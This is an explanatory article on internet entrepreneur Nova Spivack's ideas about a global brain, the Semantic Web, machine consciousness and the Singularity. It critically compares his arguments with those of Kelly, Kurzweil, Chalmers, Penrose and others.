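# Nova Spivack on the global brain, the Singularity and machine awareness

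## Who is Nova Spivack, and what does he mean by a global brain?

Nova Spivack is an American internet entrepreneur and writer who has argued since the early 2000s that the Internet is turning into a "global brain". He uses the term for the Internet's people, computers, data and links as a single information-processing system, and "global mind" for the activity of that system, as distinct from its hardware. He thinks the system can be intelligent but that people are an indispensable part of it, because he doubts that software will ever be conscious. He developed these ideas while building a company around the Semantic Web, a set of standards for labelling Web content so that software can process what it refers to. He presented that technology as the next step towards a global mind, so he had a financial interest, which he did not hide, in the future his essays forecast.

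### Career

Spivack is the main source for his early working life. In the *Biography* on his website, he writes that in his last year of high school he began working at one of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's companies, where he built software around neural networks that recognised printed characters. (He calls the firm Kurzweil Electronics in one place and Xerox Kurzweil in another.) He then joined Thinking Machines, Danny Hillis's supercomputer company, and built a hypertext network that linked information about research on the company's machines. He regards it as a precursor of the World Wide Web, though this judgement rests on his own account. By his account too, he wrote programs as a student that were meant to simulate consciousness, and their failure led him to ask whether consciousness is computable at all. He found no satisfactory answer in Western philosophy and turned to Tibetan Buddhism.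 This episode has some bearing on his later views.

Spivack's companies have more outside evidence behind them. He co-founded EarthWeb, an early Web business, in 1994, and its shares began trading in November 1998 with one of the largest first-day gains NASDAQ had seen. In 2003 he started Radar Networks. Its funding came from Vulcan Capital, the investment firm of the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, which is not fully independent because Spivack sits on its advisory board. Radar built Twine, a website where users collected and shared material about their interests and Semantic Web software organised it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2008), in *The Ninth Transition of Evolution*, reported trying it and likened it to the shared bookmarking services of the time, with more room for comments. Evri, a Web company, later bought Radar Networks.

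Spivack now runs Mindcorp.ai, which he calls an "enterprise superintelligence company". The product he describes is more modest than the label. It is software that lets teams of people and teams of AI agents work together on research, analysis and planning, and it reflects the same interest in joining people and machines into one working system.

### The Semantic Web

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, also proposed the Semantic Web. In *Consciousness and Technology* (2008), a conversation with the psychologist David Van Nuys, Spivack explained the idea using the example of a news article that mentions companies, people and places. Ordinary Web markup controls how a browser displays the words, but it doesn't distinguish a company's name from a city's. Semantic Web standards add tags that mark a name as a company, identify which company, and point to more information about it. Other tags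 do the same for people and places. A program that finds the same company tagged in two articles can then link them, without having to work out from the English that both are about the same firm.

The tags get their meaning from an "ontology", which in this field is a system of formally defined concepts. An ontology might contain the statements that a company is a type of organisation and that a person may have an employer. If an article's tags record that Acme is a company and that Sue Smith works for it, a program can return Acme in a search for organisations that employ people, even if the word "organisation" never appears in the text.

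Spivack called this "smart data" and described it as moving intelligence out of applications and into the data. He thought tagging would take less work than building software that could read ordinary prose. Such software would need to know about as much as an adult, and the language software of the mid-2000s worked only on narrow subjects. With tagging, the knowledge needed to interpret a document would be attached to the document, so any program could use it and the programs themselves could stay simple.

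Somebody still has to write the tags and agree on the categories. Spivack saw both difficulties, but he expected that software would learn to tag new text statistically once people had tagged enough examples, and that developers would settle on whichever ontologies had the most content behind them, by a kind of natural selection. Agreement turned out to be harder. Francis Heylighen (2012), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, judged the Semantic Web much more complex to build than its designers had foreseen, mostly because users cannot agree on strict categories for a world that does not divide up neatly. Language models now work directly on untagged prose, an approach Spivack thought too hard. In late 2006 he predicted that all content and applications on the Internet would be part of the Semantic Web within twenty years. That deadline falls in late 2026, and the prediction has not come true.

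### The "Minding the Planet" essays

In the late 1980s, before the Web existed, Spivack showed his grandfather, the management writer Peter Drucker, a book manuscript called "Minding the Planet", about how the Internet would bring higher forms of collective intelligence. No publisher took it, but he used the title again in 2004 for a long online essay, *Minding the Planet: From Semantic Web to Global Mind*.

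Spivack's argument starts with writing, which let people store and share information outside their heads, though the knowledge needed to interpret it stayed inside them. The next stage he proposes is a shared "metalanguage", a language about language, which encodes how to interpret and use a piece of information. Once there are common standards for it, people and programs can share the means of understanding a text along with the text. He suggested storing this material separately from the information it described, in objects he called Knowledge Objects. Several software agents, each with a different kind of expertise, could then mark up the same article.

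Emergic's *Semantic Web to Global Mind* reproduces a passage in which Spivack says that the hardware of the Internet is becoming a distributed brain, and that its ongoing activity, made up of "the software, humans and data", is the thinking of a global mind. In his account, billions of independent processors handle trillions of events, and order arises from the bottom up, without anyone directing it. Wirearchy, another blog that excerpted the essay, includes his illustration of this, John Conway's Game of Life. In it, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few local rules and produce large moving patterns without anyone drawing them.

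He adds several layers to this foundation. The Internet is the operating system and the Web is a worldwide filing system. XML, a general format for structured data, turns the files into something like a database, and the Semantic Web adds concepts and reasoning. His example is a medical journal linked to an ontology of anatomy. A search for "vascular system" would return articles about the heart, and a search for organs connected to the heart would return articles about the lungs, liver and kidneys, because the program can follow relations between concepts.

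The practical part of this argument doesn't depend on the neurological part. A search engine, for example, can use an ontology of anatomy whether or not the Internet resembles a brain. In *Spivack on metalanguage*, a reviewer at MultiLingual recommended the essay as an accessible account of metalanguage while admitting a general distrust of analogies between the Web and the brain.

Spivack returned to the subject in late 2006 with *Minding the Planet: The Meaning and Future of the Semantic Web*, which the Lifeboat Foundation republished. The later essay is more careful about difficulties and much more ambitious about the future. In it, he divided the roles in a new way, comparing the Internet with its software and content to a brain, the state of that software and content to a mind, and the people online to its consciousness. He conceded that these were "just analogies", then argued from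 general systems theory that they might be quite accurate, since systems of different sizes tend to obey the same laws. He supported this large claim only in general terms.

He also described five stages of development. First, individuals get tools that represent what they know, and then they connect that knowledge with other people's. Groups do the same, first within themselves and then with each other. In the fifth stage, the knowledge of the whole Web can be searched and viewed, and the Web acquires a representation of itself. He placed this stage in the distant future and compared the present to the age of early hominids. But he already saw "islands" of intelligence. His best example was Wikipedia, where he thought that the community that keeps correcting and extending the whole is intelligent, as its individual authors are. He doubted that the finished system would have a central node,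 because no single place could keep up with changes happening everywhere.

The essay closes with an argument for optimism. A global mind will take a long time to arrive, and only a civilisation that has learned to sustain itself will last that long. A civilisation run by criminals will not, so if a global mind ever appears, it will appear in a decent world. It is not obvious from history that bad regimes always destroy themselves. Even if they do, the conclusion is conditional and includes no estimate of how likely any civilisation is to last long enough.

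By 2008 Spivack had a timetable for the Web, which he described to Van Nuys. In it, each decade has its own number, and the emphasis alternates between the underlying technology and what the user sees.

| Stage | Years | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Web 1.0 | 1990–2000 | Underlying technology: the basic machinery of the Web |
| Web 2.0 | 2000–2010 | User experience: sites that are easier to use and more social |
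| Web 3.0 | 2010–2020 | Underlying technology: more structured, "smarter" content |
| Web 4.0 | 2020–2030 | User experience: smarter applications that use the structured content |

He imagined that in the 2020s people would always be online through mobile or embedded devices, and that they would ask for something and get one or two relevant results instead of pages to scroll through. This fairly describes how many people now use phones and chatbots. The third row is the weak one, because smarter applications did not need a Web of tagged content first.

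In the same interview Spivack told Van Nuys that he did not think the Internet on its own was a global brain, and that no amount of software would make it one. Four years earlier he had written that the Internet was "already evolving into a distributed global brain". The later statement is closer to a clarification than a retraction, because the 2004 sentence also counts humans in the activity that makes up the global mind. He did widen the meaning of "brain", from hardware in 2004 to hardware, software and content in 2006, and then to all of these plus people in 2008. In 2008 he also added the requirement that a global brain include consciousness, which he thought only people bring to it. By that definition a network of machines is not a global brain however capable it becomes, so his disagreement with people who expect such a network is partly about what the word should mean.

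### Other accounts of a global brain

The idea predates Spivack and the Internet. Heylighen traces one strand to Herbert Spencer, the nineteenth-century philosopher who saw society as an organism whose consciousness is spread through all its members. A second strand comes from the Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet and the novelist H. G. Wells, who in the 1930s imagined a universal, constantly updated store of knowledge open to everyone. A third comes from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who described a planetary layer of thought moving towards spiritual union. Peter Russell, a physicist drawn to Eastern religion, named that vision the "global brain". Spivack borrows from Wells and Teilhard. He also insists on including people, which is fairly standard. *The Global Brain FAQ*, from the research network to which Heylighen belongs, defines the global brain as a network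 of all the planet's people together with their computers and communication links.

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who designed software for a global brain, had a different idea of it from Spivack's. In the 1990s he compared the Net to the mind of a very young child who cannot yet tell herself apart from the world, and expected it to mature over a couple of decades into a "largely autonomous, globally distributed intelligent system". He thought people would at first deal with this Web mind from outside, through their screens, and later merge with it. His global brain would eventually include both humans and machines, as Spivack's does, but he expected the network to be intelligent before people joined it, while Spivack considers people a necessary part of any global brain.

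Kelly tried to turn the metaphor into a hypothesis that evidence could support or undermine. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (October 2008), he proposed that all the world's connected computing devices form a superorganism, like a bee colony. The parts are fairly independent, but some functions exist only at the level of the whole. He called this superorganism the One Machine and counted a device as part of it whenever the device was communicating over the Internet. He divided his claim into four levels, in which the superorganism is merely manufactured (I), autonomous (II), autonomous and smart (III), or autonomous and conscious (IV). Kelly suspected that the One Machine had passed the first two levels and was entering the third.

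Level I is true almost by definition. For level II, Kelly pointed to a change in network traffic. Telephone calls had followed a regular statistical pattern. Once data from many kinds of device dominated the lines, traffic came in bursts of every size, which can be a sign of internal feedback. But engineers built feedback into the Internet's basic protocols to control congestion, so this pattern does not distinguish a superorganism from a well-designed network. Kelly himself advised against making too much of it. His evidence for level III was that Google had learned to correct spelling and to translate by observing what millions of people typed. He called the result a hybrid intelligence, half human and half chip, although his formal definition mentioned only machines.

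Spivack's reply focused on that gap. In the extracts that Michel Bauwens (2008) circulated in *Building the One Machine, call for discussion*, Spivack counts human beings as part of the One Machine and says they supply most of its processors, since each nervous system contains billions. He accepts that artificial processors will eventually outnumber natural ones, within 100 to 200 years at most, a slower timeline than Kurzweil's.

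Kelly answered within days. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had described eight major transitions in evolution, from the first bounded groups of replicating molecules to human societies with language. Kelly drew on their work to propose a ninth, to a global superorganism "containing both humans and their machines". He argued that this would happen only if individual people benefited as well as the whole, as they do when they use Google and improve it by using it. He has continued to include people in the superorganism since. When Kelly (2014) described it in *Technium Unbound*, he counted four billion mobile phones, 80 quintillion transistor chips and six billion human minds.

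## Could the Internet become aware of itself?

Spivack thinks that the Internet could have a self, because a self is only a model and people can build models. He thinks the awareness would still belong to the people using it. In 2008 he told Van Nuys that the Web, including its people, would probably start to become more self-aware in "a couple of decades". He considered it highly unlikely that a single mind would say "I am the Web".

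### Crowds, groups and meta-individuals

*Towards Healthy Virtual Selves for Collective Groups*, a set of extracts from Spivack's 2008 essay on building a global mind, describes three levels of collective. The lowest is the crowd, whose members don't know about the whole. In a school of fish, for example, each fish adjusts to its neighbours, and the school turns as if it were one body. The next is the group, such as a family, an army or a company, which has some structure, usually including a chain of command, and perhaps a primitive sense of identity. Spivack thinks most groups are about as intelligent as simple animals, which is hard to reconcile with what companies and universities do. The highest is the "meta-individual", a collective so well organised that it counts as a new individual.

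To reach the top level, a collective needs a "self-construct", a model it keeps of itself and its surroundings. The model marks a boundary between inside and outside and tracks what happens on both sides, so the system can plan and adapt. Spivack considers dogs and people equally conscious but thinks people behave more intelligently because their self-constructs are more sophisticated. On this view, a system can gain a better self-construct without gaining any consciousness.

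Spivack also holds that the self is an illusion, and concludes that engineers can create a self for a collective of millions. He claims that Buddhists, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists all seem to agree that the self is an illusion. This overstates the consensus, but his conclusion requires only that a self be some kind of model.

Kelly discussed the three levels in his essay on the ninth transition, reposted as *Kevin Kelly's Latest* (2008). He suspected that closer study would find more stages, or more than one route to the top, and he thought the main difficulty was specifying exactly what becomes more structured. Spivack gives no test for when a group has become a meta-individual. He told Van Nuys that the larger a superorganism is, the less likely it is to have a single coherent thought. If so, a collective of everyone online is a poor candidate for the highest level.

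### A site that shows the world what it is thinking

Spivack had a practical idea of what a self-construct for the Web would look like. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Nova Spivack* reproduces a description of a Web service he proposed, which would rank the topics, people and events currently getting the most attention and add live opinion polls and statistics on the economy and the environment. He told Van Nuys that a stream of Twitter posts wouldn't be enough, because it contains no interpretation. He thought the site should show, for example, how opinion in the United States differs from opinion in China, and how an idea spreads from one population to another.

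Suppose a large earthquake strikes. Millions of people search for news and post about it, and the site's software turns this activity into a picture of what the world is attending to and how people feel. This picture is the Web's self-construct. Some people who see it change what they do, perhaps by sending money or turning their attention to a neglected region, and their actions change the data and therefore the picture. The software produces the picture, but only the people looking at it know what it shows. Spivack accepts that nobody could locate the system's awareness in one place, but replies that nobody can do that for a brain either.

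This account of how a large population can monitor itself is believable, but it uses "self-aware" in a weak sense. Newspapers, censuses and opinion polls have long given nations a picture of themselves that citizens read and react to. Even if a million visitors to Spivack's site each had the experience of reading a page about the world, it would not follow that the Web had an experience too.

Spivack sometimes goes further. In the essay he says that because its human members are conscious, the global superorganism is "already conscious", though without much unity. He told Van Nuys that a thought everyone in a collective felt at once was a long way off, though he wouldn't call it impossible.

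He later built something close to the mirror as a business. According to his *Biography*, his company Bottlenose analysed social media, news, television and radio as they appeared, to detect trends for more than 50 brands, governments and advertising agencies. The people being analysed mostly did not see these trends, so the feedback that was supposed to help a collective organise itself was missing.

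The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that a group might have experiences of its own. In "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015), he starts from the materialist view that consciousness depends on how matter is organised. A materialist should then accept that an alien could be conscious even if the parts of its brain were scattered over a distance. The United States also has widely scattered parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself, represents itself and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel finds the conclusion that the country is probably conscious bizarre, and offers it partly as a sign that every developed theory of mind has bizarre consequences.

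Spivack can reject the starting point, since he doesn't think organisation alone produces consciousness. But because he believes consciousness is everywhere in the substrate and nervous systems channel it, he would still have to explain why a network of several billion nervous systems could not also channel it as a single subject.

### The substrate argument

Spivack's case against conscious software appears in the P2P Foundation's *Why the One Machine won't take over*, another set of extracts from the 2008 essay, and in the conversation with Van Nuys. It runs as follows:

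1. Consciousness is probably a basic feature of the universe, like space, time and energy. Nobody measures those directly either. Physicists infer them from their effects on things they can measure.
2. People use space, time and energy but never make them. If consciousness is similar, people cannot make it, though they may be able to channel it, as a circuit channels electricity.
3. The human nervous system may do exactly that, because thought in a brain is closely connected to the quantum level of physical reality, with influences running in both directions.
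4. A program is shielded from that level. If a computer simulates a cube floating in space, nothing that happens in the space around the computer affects the cube, and engineers design the circuits to keep it that way.
5. Software will therefore probably not become conscious.

He told Van Nuys that this was not dualism, because he was proposing only one more fundamental property, not a ghost or a magic substance.

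The analogy with space and time gives weak support for treating consciousness as fundamental, because we also infer things that aren't fundamental from their effects. Economists infer inflation from its effects on prices, for example. Still, some prominent philosophers take the idea seriously, including David Chalmers, who named the "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all.

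Chris Watkins, a member of the online sustainability wiki Appropedia, read the essay in November 2008 and asked why this property of the universe couldn't be captured artificially. Bauwens replied that the burden of proof lies with people who say that machines can be conscious. That is a fair answer to someone who claims to have built a conscious machine, but Spivack's claim about what software cannot be needs support too. His comparison with electricity supports Watkins's objection, because people build devices that run on electricity even though nobody creates it.

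Spivack came close to conceding the point ten years later, when Byron Reese interviewed him for episode 53 of the podcast *Voices in AI*. Spivack (2018) announced the episode on his site on 26 June 2018, in *Hear my Epic Interview about AI & Philosophy with Gigaom*. He told Reese that a conscious machine was probably possible but might require "wiring that system to the substrate" in a way that nobody can yet imagine. He also said he had built an experimental device, in an unnamed laboratory, that seemed to combine information processing with such a connection. Near the end of the interview he described the device much more cautiously, as a physics experiment that might be able to measure observation but was not conscious. He gave no design or data, so the device adds nothing to the evidence.

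In the same interview, Spivack said that knowing is "baked into the substrate", so that whatever exists is already known, without any need for a self to know it. If so, it isn't obvious why a machine arranged to act as if it knew things would lack knowing, since a computer exists as much as a brain does. Spivack recognized this difficulty, which he called "the big question", and answered it with the suggestion about wiring.

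His argument therefore depends mostly on the contrast between connected brains and shielded programs, which is less sharp than he makes it. The simulated cube consists of electrical charges in a chip, and a cosmic ray that strikes the chip can change it. Digital circuits ignore most small disturbances, but neurons ignore many as well, since a neuron either fires or doesn't. Engineers can also easily remove the shielding by having a computer take its random numbers from a quantum source. Quantum events then affect its calculations, but hardly anyone would call it conscious for that reason. Spivack needs a particular kind of connection, and in 2008 he did not specify one. In the essay he also set aside the question of whether quantum effects change what the brain does, although his contrast depends on the answer.

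Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of, have a different objection. Chalmers gave a well-known version of it in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves as before and still reports vivid colours. If the final, all-silicon brain has no experience, then experience either vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, which seems arbitrary, or faded gradually. If it faded, a perfectly rational person would at some stage sincerely describe bright red while experiencing almost nothing. Chalmers finds that very implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious.

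This is awkward for Spivack because Chalmers is also sympathetic to treating consciousness as basic, but thinks that the laws connecting it to matter depend on organisation. Spivack's best reply, a position he later moved towards, is that no digital chip could copy a neuron exactly because neurons use processes that computers cannot reproduce. This reply turns the dispute into a question about neurons, which experiments could in principle settle.

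Spivack also told Reese that many people believe in what he calls "magical complexity theory", the idea that a system becomes conscious once it has enough parts. He doesn't deny that intelligence can emerge from simple rules, only that consciousness emerges with it. His objection is reasonable against films in which a computer network suddenly wakes up, but it doesn't address the more serious theories. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that an earlier survey by Patrick Butlin and colleagues relied on theories that require particular kinds of computational organisation. Under those theories, a very large system without that organisation would not qualify as conscious.

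### The double-slit experiment and the Global Consciousness Project

If consciousness is as basic as energy, it should have measurable effects. In 2008 Spivack suggested that the double-slit experiment might show one. Physicists send particles one at a time towards a barrier with two slits, and the places where they land gradually form a pattern of stripes. If a detector records which slit each particle passes through, the stripes disappear. Spivack took this to mean that observation changes the physical outcome.

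In standard quantum mechanics, though, "observation" does not require an observer with a mind. The stripes disappear whenever a particle leaves a trace of its path in its surroundings, whether or not anyone looks at the trace. In 2004 Lucia Hackermüller and colleagues in Vienna demonstrated this by heating large carbon molecules before sending them through gratings. The hotter molecules gave off more light, which carried away information about where they had been, and the pattern faded.

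Spivack asked Reese why the barrier itself doesn't count as an observer. The same principle explains this, because an ordinary barrier keeps no usable record of which slit the particle took. By 2018 Spivack accepted that detectors, not people, make the observation in these experiments. He added that a person eventually looks at the data and that nobody can say what happened before then. Physicists still disagree about why a measurement has one definite result, and a few have given consciousness a role. The experiment is compatible with their view but does not support it over the others.

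He also told Reese that a variant called the quantum eraser proves that an observation can act backwards in time, but it does not prove this. In the delayed version of the experiment, the overall pattern on the screen stays the same whatever the experimenters do afterwards, and stripes appear only when they use later measurements to sort the hits into subsets.

Spivack's evidence for a collective effect came from the Global Consciousness Project, which the psychologist Roger Nelson started at Princeton in 1998. The project ran a worldwide network of devices that turn electronic noise into random numbers. Its members picked major events and tested whether the output departed from chance around those times. Spivack told Van Nuys that the devices became "highly correlated" during events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that this was evidence for the possibility of a collective consciousness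 acting on the physical world. (Ten years later he told Reese that he had seen such things as telepathy happen, even in a laboratory.)

After about 500 events, the project reported odds against chance of more than a trillion to one. But the average deviation for a single event was only about a third of a standard deviation, far from the striking synchrony that Spivack described. Critics focused on the project's freedom to choose events and time windows. Edwin May and James Spottiswoode reanalysed the data for 11 September and found that the apparent effect depended on the window the project had chosen. Peter Bancel, who had worked on the project's statistics for years, concluded in 2017 that the data did not support global consciousness. He preferred to explain them by an equally strange effect linked to the experimenters' own goals. Even if something did disturb the devices, that would not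 show that humanity had a shared experience.

### His theory since 2024

Spivack has written a great deal about consciousness in recent years. His site lists 56 posts for April 2026 alone, many of them on this subject. His basic picture of reality still resembles the one he gave in 2008. *The Golden Bridge* (Spivack, 2024) calls the ground of both existence and awareness "Alpha", which plays much the same role as the earlier substrate. *Alpha Theory* (Spivack, 2024) adds the "Transiad", an unlimited network of possible states and transitions, some of which no computer could calculate.

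The argument against conscious software has changed more. *On The Formal Necessity of Trans-Computational Processing for Sentience* (Spivack, 2025) bases it on the theory of computation. Spivack defines "perfect self-containment" as a system's having a complete, lossless model of its entire current state within itself, including the model itself. He argues that no ordinary computer can have this. He then postulates that real self-awareness exists and requires it. He concludes that sentient beings must use some other kind of processing, which he calls "transputation". His possible examples include black holes and the universe as a whole.

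The argument depends almost entirely on the postulate. No system with a finite number of states can fit a full copy of itself into one of its own parts, so a finite brain would fail the test along with the computer. People are also plainly self-aware without a complete model of themselves, since nobody can report the state of their own neurons. Spivack replies that when awareness is aware only of itself, nothing is left to represent. But his definition requires a model of the whole system, and a person who notices being aware has not modelled a whole brain. The requirement is surprising because Spivack had earlier argued that a rough, useful self-construct was enough for a self.

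On 7 May 2026 Spivack published a newer version, *Turing-Computability Excludes Phenomenal Consciousness*, which combines two theorems that he proved with the proof checker Lean. The first is that no computer program can reproduce transputation for every input, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. The second is that systems applying a fixed computable rule fall outside his formal category of sentient systems. He counts language models among the excluded systems, because a trained model applies the same fixed function to each new stretch of text. In his view, adding memory, tools or written-out reasoning makes no difference.

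Spivack's proofs establish what follows from his definitions, but he acknowledges that whether those definitions describe consciousness is the main philosophical question left. He defines the sentient category partly by the ability to make choices non-algorithmically, so a system that runs entirely on algorithms is excluded by definition. Someone who thinks conscious choice is itself an algorithm has no reason to accept that condition.

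Other researchers share some of Spivack's suspicion of purely digital minds, though their arguments do not require his metaphysics of Alpha. Kleiner, in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that if consciousness is a computation, it must be of a kind that cannot be separated from its hardware, which recalls Spivack's older complaint about shielding. Lerchner (2026), at Google DeepMind, argues that if a machine were conscious, it would be because of its physical make-up, not its program. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, considers conscious AI unlikely on present trends but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

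Spivack has grown more confident over the years. In 2008 he wrote that programs would "probably" not become conscious. *The Fundamental Proof That Consciousness Transcends Computation* says that the question has an answer "with mathematical certainty". He has also become more explicit that the answer does not cover every machine. *Can Machines Become Conscious?* rejects both "yes, inevitably" and "no, never", and offers three conditions that a conscious machine would have to meet. *How to Build a Sentient Machine* leaves open whether meeting all three would be enough.

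In the May 2026 article, Spivack suggests that a machine might be sentient if it could rewrite its own computing process while running, or if it used physical processes that no computer can calculate. Under his own theorem, rewriting itself cannot be enough, because an ordinary computer can simulate a program that does this. A sentient machine would therefore need physical processes that can't be computed, and nobody has shown that even a brain contains one.

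## What has he said about the Singularity, and where?

Spivack spoke at one Singularity Summit, in San Jose on 25 October 2008. He gave his opinions about the Singularity itself mostly in a blog post and an interview from about the same time, and in his conversation with Reese ten years later. He expects machines to do more computing than people eventually, but later than Kurzweil does, and he doubts that more computing alone would make them intelligent.

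### The 2008 Singularity Summit

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded the annual Singularity Summit in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), from late August, lists Spivack, as chief executive of Radar Networks, among 21 participants in that year's event. A longer announcement, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), also lists his product Twine among the event's partners.

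An announcement shows only whom the organisers expected to speak, and four of the 21 have no talk for that year in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index of recordings from 2006 to 2011. They are the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy, Thiel, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. They may have dropped out or spoken without being recorded. Spivack has an entry, "Collective intelligence and the emerging global brain", so he almost certainly gave the talk. It is his only talk in the index, and the only one listed for him in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive that also covers the 2012 conference.

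He did not take part in that day's debate on the Singularity. The IBM researcher Modha (2008) reports in *Singularity Summit 2008* that Kurzweil debated the science journalist John Horgan, and that Glenn Zorpette of the magazine IEEE Spectrum moderated.

It is harder to establish what Spivack said in his own talk. *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008* (Modha, 2009) announced that videos of the event were online, and MIRI lists an audio file of Spivack's talk but no transcript. *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), the longest account by an audience member, covers most of the speakers but not Spivack. These written records give only the title of his talk, which suggests the subject of his essays more than the Singularity.

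Two other sources show what Spivack thought at the time. Van Nuys published his interview with him six days after the Summit. Spivack's reply to Kelly about the One Machine also dates from around then, since Make's *Global SuperOrganism* (2008) recommended Kelly's essay on 24 October and Bauwens had quoted the reply by 1 November.

### What Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

Van Nuys had understood the Singularity to mean the Internet becoming conscious. Spivack corrected him, explaining that the idea came from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and concerned machines becoming far more intelligent than people. Those machines would then make all further inventions, and people would be unable to predict what came next. Vinge, also a mathematician and computer scientist, had argued in a 1993 paper that technology would soon create such entities, and that the change would be comparable to the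 rise of human life on Earth. At the Summit, Vinge repeated his earlier forecast that this would happen by 2030 unless a major disaster intervened. He also advised forecasters to think in scenarios, because he expected trend lines to fail.

Kurzweil bases his case on trend lines. He argues that progress is accelerating, while most people expect it to continue at its present speed. He therefore expects, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045.

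Horgan replied at the Summit that many technologies do not progress in this way, giving the examples of nuclear fusion, gene therapy, and the treatment of cancer, mental illness and infectious disease. Wood reports that Kurzweil agreed that some technologies progress slowly and limited his claim to those that turn into information technologies, as he thought medicine was doing. This answers Horgan's examples but weakens his own argument, because cheaper computing helps medicine only to the extent that a lack of computing holds medicine back, and the same is true of intelligence.

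### Spivack's timeline

Spivack accepts Kurzweil's curve for the growth of computing. He told Van Nuys that this growth seemed to continue through wars and recessions, and that if it went on, the computation in one human brain would cost about a dollar by 2030 or 2040. Before the end of the century, he said, a machine costing between a few thousand and a few million dollars could exceed the computing power of all human brains combined.

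That is sooner than the 100 to 200 years he allowed in the post on the One Machine. The two answers are compatible if the shorter one assumes the usual estimates of the brain's computing power and the longer one allows for those estimates being much too low. He also thought Kurzweil expected machines to outcompute humanity in the latter half of the century. In his book, Kurzweil predicts that machines will already be far ahead of all human brains by 2045, so the two men disagreed by more than Spivack supposed.

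Spivack also doubts whether computation amounts to intelligence. He told Van Nuys that intelligence is "a very highly refined form of computation" with a particular structure, which faster chips do not supply. He says believers in the Singularity would respond by scanning a brain, copying it neuron by neuron into a computer and running the copy, without having to understand how it works. Modha described a version of this plan at the Summit. His laboratory had simulated a rat brain at a tenth of its natural speed, and he expected to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018, which did not happen.

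Reese brought up a simpler case, the nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons. Scientists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s but still cannot fully reproduce the worm's behaviour in software. This supports Spivack's caution about copying brains, but it isn't evidence for processing at some deeper level. A wiring map leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, which is enough to explain much of the difficulty.

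A learning program can also find the structure, a possibility Spivack did not consider in 2008. Programmers give a neural network a simple task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its predictions improve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add computing power, data and network size. Spivack was right that computing power alone does nothing, but with a good learning procedure, developers can use more of it to make more capable software, so Kurzweil's curve is more relevant than Spivack allowed.

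His own expectations for machines varied within a few weeks. Futurismic's *Turn on, jack in, zone out* quotes a passage from the post in which he imagined machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence "a billionfold", with people still supplying the awareness. He told Van Nuys that machines would not be very smart and would basically be "glorified video cameras". The first view fits his distinction between intelligence and consciousness, but the second makes sense only if intelligence needs consciousness or something else that computers lack.

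### Computation inside neurons

Spivack's main reason for a later date is that each neuron may contain a vast number of smaller processors. He had in mind microtubules, thin tubes made of many copies of the protein tubulin, which help cells keep their shape and move material inside them. In the post, he cites "recent research" as evidence that computation takes place at this level.

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed the best-known theory of this kind. Penrose began with Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so human understanding must go beyond any algorithm. The usual objection is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and people have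 no infallible way of knowing that. Penrose looked to quantum physics for a process that no algorithm could reproduce, and Hameroff proposed that it takes place in microtubules.

In *Consciousness in the Universe* (2014), Hameroff and Penrose compare the computing power their theory implies with a conventional estimate of about 10¹⁶ operations per second for the whole brain. If a neuron contains a billion tubulins, each switching ten million times a second, one neuron could reach 10¹⁶ by itself. A brain of a hundred billion neurons would then reach 10²⁷, a hundred billion times the conventional estimate.

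Spivack did not calculate how long a delay this would cause, but a rough illustration is easy to make. Suppose that a brain performs 10¹² times more computation than Kurzweil assumed, and that the capacity of computers doubles every 18 months. Since 10¹² is about 2⁴⁰, computers need 40 more doublings, which take 60 years. If machines would otherwise have overtaken humanity between 2050 and 2100, they now do so between 2110 and 2160, within Spivack's range. (The transcript of the Van Nuys interview has him saying that the brain's computing may be "12 times deeper" than scientists think. A factor of twelve would add only about five years, so he probably meant twelve orders of magnitude.)

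This delay affects only the simulation of brains. An AI system built on another design doesn't have to reproduce what happens inside a neuron, just as a calculator does arithmetic without copying an accountant's brain.

The physicist Max Tegmark raised the best-known objection to the quantum theory in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000). A quantum system can be in a combination of several states at once, but contact with its surroundings destroys the combination, a process called decoherence. Tegmark calculated that in a warm, wet brain this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule. Nerve signals take a thousandth of a second or more, at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different arrangement from theirs, and their corrected figure was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. That is still shorter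 than a nerve signal, so they also suggested ways a cell might shield its microtubules.

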